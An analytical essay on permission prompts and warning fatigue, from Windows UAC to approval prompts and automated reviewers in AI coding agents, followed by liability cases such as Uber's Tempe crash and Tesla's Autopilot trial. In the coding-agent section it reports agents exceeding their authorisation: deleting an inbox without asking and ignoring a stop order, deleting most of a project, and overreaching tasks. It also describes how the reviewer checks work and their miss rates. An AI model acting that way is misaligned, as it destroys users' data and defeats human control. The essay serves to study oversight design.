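Microsoft intended its prompts partly to influence software companies. Most Windows programs had been written to run with the right to change anything on the computer, which malicious software could also use. Russinovich (2009), in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, explains that the main goal was to let more people use Windows without such broad rights, which was practical only if developers wrote programs that did not need them. Prompts that kept interrupting a program's users gave its developer a reason to fix it.

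This seems to have worked. Fathi reports that the number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, though people also install less software as a computer gets older. On the German factory machines, operators who bypassed a guard hid the design fault from the manufacturer. Microsoft refused to let users exempt a program from the prompts to avoid a similar problem, since developers might then have stopped fixing their software.

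Vista prompted users for every system-level change, and Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. For Windows 7, Microsoft reduced the prompts that Windows caused and offered four settings for when to prompt, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* lists. The new default prompted users when other programs tried to make system-level changes, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves.

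Microsoft tested the new default by giving it to half of a group of users and leaving the other half with all the prompts. *Update on UAC* (DeVaan, 2009) reports that people found the prompts irritating if they saw more than two in a session. Users saw more than two in about 15% of sessions with all the prompts and 4% with the new default. The two groups showed no meaningful difference in how often malicious software got onto their computers. DeVaan doesn't give the infection rates or group sizes, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

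Security researchers found a serious flaw in the test version of Windows 7. The Register (2009) reported that turning the prompts off no longer required approval, so malicious software might do it silently while the user believed the prompts were still on. DeVaan replied that such software would already have to be running on the computer, and that the prompts could not reliably stop it by then. Many readers were unconvinced. One compared the situation to having a guest, who needn't ask before taking a drink from the fridge but should ask before removing the lock from a bedroom door.

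Microsoft relented and announced in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that changing the prompt level would itself require confirmation. People rarely change that setting, so they would see almost no additional prompts. The confirmation would also make it harder for someone to disable the safeguard without the user noticing.

### Did fewer warnings restore attention?

As prompts in Vista became less frequent, the share that users approved rose slightly, from 89% to 91%. Fathi worried that people were approving them out of habit, and Russinovich wrote that the vast majority did not read them.

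However, an approval rate is a poor measure of attention when nearly every request is legitimate. If one prompt in 1,000 came from malicious software, users who began refusing all of those prompts would lower the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The same is true of approval rates for AI agents. To find out whether people are paying attention, a researcher has to know how they respond to requests they should refuse.

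The app-store experiment could measure this because the researchers knew which apps students should reject. Students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high when the warning came after a break of at least a day. This suggests that less frequent warnings restore some attention, but the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be close to zero.

Improving prompts may help more than showing fewer of them. In Microsoft's usability tests of new designs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing the prompt, compared with 13% in the earlier Vista study. The new designs showed where a file came from and highlighted verified publishers. These facts are probably easier to convey than the risk of a network attack, which may be why certificate warnings improved understanding so little. Microsoft did not report whether the people who understood the new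 prompts were better at refusing harmful software.

*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they met a real warning. Their reasons for obeying or ignoring it varied and depended on the situation, and the researchers did not find that habituation or any other single problem dominated. Fewer false warnings would still save users time, but would not correct the belief that a warning on a bank's site is safe to ignore because the bank has good security.

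## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

Windows users found permission prompts irritating when they saw more than two in a session. A programmer working with an AI coding agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds a day. The companies that make these agents can record the answers, and in 2026 they published figures on how rarely people refuse. That August, the AI company Anthropic began using an automated reviewer by default, instead of a person, to answer the prompts.

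A coding agent combines a language model with a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's requests. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model then requests a step, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The harness returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues point out that a session may include hundreds of steps and that the agent has the same access to the computer as its user (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

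### When an agent asks for approval

An approval prompt interrupts this loop by showing the user the next step and waiting for a yes or no. When Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer for Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026, the agent asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

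OpenAI's agent, Codex, asks for approval less often because it works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project and run commands without asking. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex needs approval for steps that reach outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet or editing files in other folders.

An approval prompt is more dependable than an instruction to the model, because the harness blocks the action until the user approves it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and did not stop when she told it to.

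### How users get fewer prompts

A Claude Code user can click "don't ask again" to let similar commands run without a prompt from then on. An allow-rule in a settings file does the same for every command that matches a pattern. Users can also switch between several modes with a keystroke, according to Anthropic's documentation. One mode accepts file edits automatically. Another, "bypass permissions", removes nearly all prompts, although Anthropic notes that rules forbidding particular actions still apply.

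A narrow allow-rule can be sensible. Letting the agent run the project's tests without asking gives up little oversight, since the user would approve that command every time. But a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes, which is close to letting it do anything.

Many users have written broad allow-rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as permissive. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

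Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some time bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both people who once exempted a harmless command and people who never see a prompt. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, better indicates how often people work without prompts.

People who work at AI companies also bypass approval prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that started another agent with no restrictions. These users presumably understood the risk better than most, so the burden of answering prompts explains their choice better than ignorance does.

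Users who switch off protection can lose their work. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents that damaged or exposed files, or could have. In one, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The German factory workers who bypassed a machine guard for one task took a similar risk, because they usually left it bypassed afterwards.

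Zhong and colleagues list automatic approval as a cause in 80 of the 290 reports. This count doesn't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because nobody knows what share of all agent use had them switched off. In 31 reports, which may overlap with the 80, the user got a prompt that gave too little information. A prompt usually shows a command, such as one that runs a script, but not which files the script will change, so even a careful reader may not be able to tell whether to approve it.

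### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, they accepted 97%. Anthropic thinks many people approve prompts by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work.

Users may well be approving prompts by reflex, but the approval rate can't show this because nearly every request is harmless. The same was true of Windows prompts. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom can't explain that rate. Claude Code's users refuse about 300 of every 10,000 prompts, so if only 10 of those are dangerous, nearly all the refusals must be for other reasons.

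The comparison with plans has a similar problem, because people can reject a safe plan for being a poor way to do the job. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Still, the 39% shows that users are willing to reject a proposal they can evaluate.

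The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is harder to interpret. Allow-rules should have lowered the rate by removing prompts that people always approve. Users may have become less attentive, but the agents may also have improved, or the more cautious users may have moved to the automated reviewer.

### One dangerous command in each session

In an experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic directly tested people's attention to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

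The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

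Requiring approval from both the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The testers were also worse at spotting the commands that the reviewer missed, refusing only 5% of them.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline resembles the habituation researchers have measured with security warnings. However, Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show each tester a dangerous command, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

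Applied to 10,000 prompts of which 10 are dangerous, these rates would give:

| Who reviews the prompts | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| People early in a session | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| People on average | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| People after 50 prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Automated reviewer | 8.9 | 1.1 |

At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured in March, the reviewer would also block about 40 harmless actions, so only about 18% of its blocks would be correct. People tend to stop responding to an alarm that unreliable. But these blocks go to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task, so the false alarms don't make anyone less attentive.

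The testers may well have done worse than developers would on their own projects. They had no code of their own to lose and were presumably keen to finish the task, like the participants in the early laboratory studies of browser warnings. On the other hand, a harmful step in real work may look routine and be harder to spot than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the agent and wanted to make the reviewer the default. The reviewer is probably good at recognising commands that Anthropic considers clearly dangerous, so the 89% may overstate its performance too.

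These weaknesses make the exact figures doubtful, but the gap is very large. Even if developers were four times as attentive on their own projects as the testers were, they would catch only about 54% of the dangerous commands.

### What other researchers found

Yan's experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%, at least for a short time. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

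Yan's participants had nothing real to lose either, so the lack of consequences probably can't explain all of the coding testers' poor performance. But Yan's participants had some advantages over the testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which described an action in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. They spent about 8 seconds on each prompt, and at that pace 10,000 prompts would take about 22 hours.

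For a second group, a model let 8 of the harmless actions through and referred the other 10 actions to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the request. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions. If people had missed these actions mainly because of too many needless prompts, this group should have done better. Some participants may have liked the unrequested help. More than 80% in each group approved the assistant's offer to call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call.

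A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of those they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so feeling in control is not a reliable sign that a permission system is working.

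Developers differ in how carefully they read permission requests from AI coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

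More than three-quarters of respondents said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests still prevents a disaster by catching one like that.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired. A harness that offers "don't ask again" after several quick approvals could turn a lapse of attention into a permanent rule.

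In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. The overall figure was similar for developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) and for the rest (67%). Careful code review can't make up for an unread prompt, because the finished code may not show that the agent deleted or exposed a file.

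Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps developers who follow security news are more honest about what counts as close review. Even so, warning people about lost data doesn't look like a promising way to get them to read prompts.

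Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without checking them. Careful people may be more inclined to look at diffs, but it is also plausible that people check more when they have something concrete to check.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. They are useful because the researchers don't sell coding agents and still found that many developers approve requests without reading them closely.

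### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to study how people's use of the agent changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

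Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would be a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone. But part of the increase in interruptions may occur because users who have switched off prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it.

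The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, at 32%, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. An expert who notices that the agent has misunderstood a bug may still miss a dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones, or notice it too late. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones.

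### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's reviewer, called auto mode, uses a separate model to read the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and judge whether the user has authorised that action. The model doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so they can't influence its decision. Routine steps such as reading a file skip the review. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

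The reviewer first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever was blocked. In the March tests, the slower check cut the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms so that the agent could keep working.

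The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions in which an agent working for an Anthropic employee went further than the employee wanted. In one example Anthropic adapted from its records, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the closest name, which might have belonged to someone else. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

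| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real overreaching actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026: artificial overreaching actions | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026: 1,053 planted commands | 11% |

The one test on real actions gave the highest miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested Anthropic's reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above 17%. Those tasks were harder than ordinary work, so the miss rate can't be applied to all sessions, but ambiguous requests are common enough for the result to matter.

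OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions. The sandbox allows 9,280 without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and rejects 7. The agent finds a safer alternative for 4 of those 7 and stops to ask the user about the other 3, so the user gets 3 questions instead of 720. On these figures, the sandbox prevents far more prompts than the reviewer does, without judging anyone's intentions.

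OpenAI therefore advises users who get too many reviews of mundane actions to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder the agent needs. The ISO 14119 method for machine guards also starts by removing the reason to defeat the safeguard.

### Did the reviewer prevent harm in real sessions?

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

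This evidence comes from people's own work, unlike the experiment with paid testers. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. A difference that large is plausible, because an agent that works longer without stopping has more chances to trigger a flag.

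Users also choose the mode to suit the job. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches back to checking each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more work in which a mistake can cause serious damage, so they will look worse even if the checking helps.

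Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The blocks may have been useful, but false blocks alone could produce that rate. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

### Prompts or a reviewer?

The best argument for replacing prompts with a reviewer is that many users have already given prompts up. A quarter of sessions start in bypass mode, where a reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions is still much better than no check. The reviewer probably also catches far more than users who still get prompts but click through them. It lets those users work without interruption, which removes their main reason to write a rule that allows nearly everything.

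The maker of Cursor, like its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI, has built an automated reviewer, and in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also argue that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. All three companies benefit when customers let agents do more work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. But Wu and colleagues describe much the same problem, as do Salerno and colleagues.

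Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for a user who reads every request, and that it was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems. In August, the company still recommended that people review important changes to live systems themselves. The software developer Simon Willison points out that even in the planted-command test, 11% of the dangerous actions would have gone ahead.

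Longer runs could also offset part of the reviewer's benefit. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. In the experiment, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the reviewer let through 11%, so an agent under the reviewer could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. With the 17% miss rate from March, it could attempt about five times as many. A company that adopts the reviewer and then greatly expands what its agents do could therefore end up with more accidents than before, although working longer between interruptions doesn't in itself mean attempting that many more dangerous commands.

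The reviewer also checks only for dangerous or unauthorised actions, whereas developers mostly step in because the agent has misunderstood the task. Users can still watch the agent, reject its plans and review the finished code, but they may take longer to notice some problems. Trębacz and colleagues add that OpenAI's reviewer "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

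Designers can also make mistakes reversible, so that fewer actions need approval in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from users. The file system can restore deleted and overwritten files, but it can't take back a password that the agent has already sent, so it still prompts the user for approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

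Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. Users can still choose manual approval, as Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, does for live systems. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and said that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

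## Who is held responsible when a safeguard is off

The Gusto engineer who lets an AI agent run commands considers himself responsible for what happens. When an accident happens after someone disables or ignores a safeguard, legal responsibility often falls first on the user, but it can also extend to the user's employer and the company that made the product. Prosecutors may charge people or companies with crimes. Separately, an injured person can sue for compensation, usually by arguing that someone was negligent or that a product was defective.

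### The operator in Tempe

Uber had relied on one employee, the backup driver, instead of the Volvo's emergency braking, and prosecutors charged only her over the Tempe crash. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), prosecutors originally charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

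In Arizona, negligent homicide requires causing a death. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone is hurt. The conviction therefore punished the operator for the risk she created, and no court had to decide how much she contributed to the death.

Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television. They said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

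Prosecutors in another county, who handled the decision because the local county had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign, had already decided not to charge the company. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) reports that they found "no basis for criminal liability" and did not explain why. Uber had settled with the victim's family on undisclosed terms little more than a week after the crash. As a result, no trial examined Uber's choices. In *Why Wasn't Uber Charged in a Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash*, Marshall quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thought a criminal case might have explored what it means to build faulty technology.

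Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the NTSB named the driver as the probable cause even though it recognised that repeated uneventful trips wear down a driver's vigilance. The objection has some force, although this driver looked at a phone for a third of the trip, which is different from drifting attention. The driver's conviction may have given other test operators a reason to put their phones away. But only Uber could restore the second employee in the car and the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and it did both without being convicted.

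### The steam train at Wootton Bassett

British authorities punished both the user and the company in a case where nobody was hurt. The account below comes from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016).

British trains have two linked safeguards. The Automatic Warning System sounds a horn before signals that require a train to slow or stop, and before some speed restrictions. On the steam locomotive Tangmere, if the driver did not press a button within 2.7 seconds, the brakes came on for about a minute. The Train Protection and Warning System brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

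On 7 March 2015, the steam locomotive Tangmere was pulling a charter train towards a temporary speed restriction. The driver took too long (4.1 seconds) to respond to the warning horn, so the brakes came on automatically. The rules required him to stop and contact the signaller. Instead he let the fireman know the brakes had come on, expecting him to open a valve that released them, and the fireman opened it.

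Neither man fully understood that the open valve also disabled the second safeguard, whose display still looked normal. Distracted by all this, the driver missed a yellow signal. The next signal was red. The protection system detected that the train was approaching it too fast, but its command to brake had no effect, and the driver saw the signal too late to stop before it. The train ran about 550 metres past the signal and stopped across a junction that a passenger train had cleared less than a minute earlier. With the system working, the train would still have overrun the signal, but it would have stopped clear of the other train's path.

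The crew opened the valve to avoid being stopped each time the driver missed a warning. False alarms had little to do with the decision. The driver was prone to miss correct warnings because the horn was barely louder than the noise in the cab, and he had his head out of the window to see past the steam and smoke. Once stopped, a steam train was slow to start again and might delay others behind it.

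Other crews had done the same. The company could supply data for only three other days of main-line running, and on two of them someone had used the valve to release the brakes. A seal on the valve should have revealed this, but staff routinely removed the seals and nobody asked why. The recorder channel that monitored the valve had been broken for more than ten months, and the company did not routinely check recorder data anyway.

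The Rail Accident Investigation Branch does not assign blame, so the prosecution fell to the rail regulator. The Office of Rail and Road's *Train operator fined for safety failings* (2016) describes the outcome. Both defendants pleaded guilty:

| Defendant | What the law required | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | take reasonable care for others, and not misuse safety equipment | four months in prison, suspended for 18 months |
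| West Coast Railway Company | protect employees and the public as far as reasonably practicable | £200,000 fine and £64,000 in costs |

The driver also had to do 80 hours of unpaid work, according to SHP's *£200k fine following West Coast steam train near miss*. The regulator faulted the company for lacking the procedures, training and monitoring that would have stopped crews from misusing the system.

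British law made holding the company responsible easier than it would have been in Tempe. The offences concern the failure to keep people safe, so the regulator did not need to wait for a death or prove that the company had caused one. The company was also responsible for the conditions that led crews to open the valve, which no single driver could change.

In October 2015, seven months after the incident, a fireman working for the same company bypassed a braking command on another locomotive to save time. A near miss and an official investigation had not been enough to end the practice. The court had not yet sentenced anyone, so the bypass is not evidence about the effect of the penalties.

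### Doctors who override an alert

Prosecutors rarely charge doctors over a bad prescription, but patients can sue them for malpractice. In the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. Overriding an alert doesn't prove either of these, but it leaves a record that the doctor received a specific warning, often with the time and the reason the doctor selected for the override. The patient's lawyer can use that record.

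The doctor can reply that the patient needed the drug or that competent colleagues override the same alert every day. That defence would be much stronger for some alerts than for others. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers judged most overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but few overrides of kidney-function alerts. Few published court decisions seem to depend on an overridden alert, so researchers have asked mock jurors instead.

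In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case. An AI system recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care, but doctors who rejected a nonstandard recommendation and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

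Most drug alerts recommend the cautious, standard choice, so the result suggests that overriding one adds to a doctor's legal risk. But participants may have been reacting mainly to the doctor's departure from standard care, and the AI's advice made that departure look worse.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested disagreement more directly. American adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed (652 participants) or a missed cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient in four of the five versions:

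| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its findings are false | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI was clearly worse off legally than one who had worked alone. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave little or no protection, since the differences from working alone could be due to chance. From a purely legal standpoint, a radiologist might therefore prefer to order another scan whenever the AI reports a positive finding, even one that looks false, or to work without the AI.

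Participants were far more lenient in the brain-bleed case when they knew that half of the AI's findings were false. The effect in the cancer case was too small to rule out chance. Precision may therefore matter in court as well as when a doctor decides whether to act on an alert, and a hospital that records how often its alerts are right could help a doctor who had good reason to dismiss one.

Both studies asked individuals to judge short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate for hours, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible. Doctors presumably know that an ignored warning looks bad after a patient is harmed. Yet the clinicians in the New York study accepted almost no drug alerts, so any fear of malpractice they felt did not make them follow the warnings.

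### Do lawsuits produce too many warnings?

Liability can also affect the safeguard before any user sees it. The argument that it makes alerts worse has four steps:

1. A missing warning is easier to sue over than a surplus one.
2. Makers therefore include warnings of doubtful value.
3. The extra warnings lower precision.
4. Users respond by ignoring the warnings or switching them off.

The first step is convincing for alerts on a screen. A patient harmed by a drug interaction that the software omitted can point to the omission, but a patient whose doctor missed a vital alert among fifty trivial ones has to show that the combined effect of the trivial ones caused the mistake.

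This argument is less convincing when the safeguard takes action, because a car that brakes for nothing can cause a collision, and the driver behind can sue. American regulators have investigated Tesla and Honda over needless braking, so a carmaker can get into trouble for braking needlessly as well as for failing to brake. Uber's delay before braking shows how far a designer may go for fear of false activations.

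Drug-interaction databases are the best-known example of the second step. In *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) discussed how alerts that cover too many interactions could expose doctors to lawsuits, and saw expert agreement on the important interactions as a way to reduce that risk. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems Could Be Modified To Reduce 'Alert Fatigue' While Still Minimizing The Risk Of Litigation*, Kesselheim, Cresswell and colleagues (2011) examined the makers' fear of being sued if they removed alerts. They concluded that makers could trim their lists without high legal risk, and called for clearer standards to reassure them.

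If they are right, makers warn too much partly because they misjudge the law. This doesn't refute the argument, because fear of liability can shape a product even when the legal risk is small. But it suggests that correcting the misjudgment would be an easier remedy than changing liability law. Experts have since reached some of the agreement that both papers called for. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2012), in *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records*, reported a panel's list of 15 interactions that should always produce an alert.

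Other evidence suggests that lawsuits are only part of the cause. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) describes contracts that shifted liability from software makers to the hospitals and doctors using their products. A maker with such a contract faces less legal risk from a missing alert. Hospitals also add noise themselves, as the San Francisco hospital did when it turned a silent heart-rhythm message into a beep. A long list of alerts is also easier to compile than a ranked one, and easier to sell as complete.

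The second step is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it properly by comparing alerts from similar makers under strict and lenient liability rules.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a system gives 100 alerts, 30 of them for real hazards, and its maker adds 200 doubtful alerts, 4 of them for real hazards. Precision, the share of alerts that are for real hazards, falls from 30% to about 11%. If doctors responded to alerts at a rate matching their precision, as most of Bliss's students did, they would act on 9 of the 30 real hazards before the change and about 4 of the 34 afterwards. Patients would be less safe, though the maker could truthfully tell a court that its product now covered more hazards.

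Laboratory results like Bliss's support the fourth step more clearly than hospital data do. Doctors might still ignore the alerts they now wrongly dismiss even if the list were shorter.

### Tesla and the driver who dropped his phone

In 2025, a Florida jury heard the opposite complaint, that a manufacturer had restricted and warned its users too little. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

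According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot guarded against inattention by shutting off if the driver's hands were off the wheel for too long, but the driver could turn it back on immediately by shifting into park and then into drive. The plaintiffs called this a defect. They also objected that Autopilot worked on any road with lane markings, although Tesla had designed it for limited-access highways, and that it neither warned the driver, McGee, nor braked for the obstacle.

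Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, for a fatal Model S crash in Florida. That defense had worked before. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that a jury cleared the company in an earlier case brought by a driver who had been drinking. In the Florida case, the victims were bystanders. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial partly because McGee said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. McGee's own fault did not automatically make him solely responsible.

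In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. McGee had already settled. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla has appealed, and a coalition of business groups supports it in the *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The groups point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. They also argue that few cars in 2019 had the extra features the victims' side wanted, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused more false braking. In their view, the verdict discourages safer cars because Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance.

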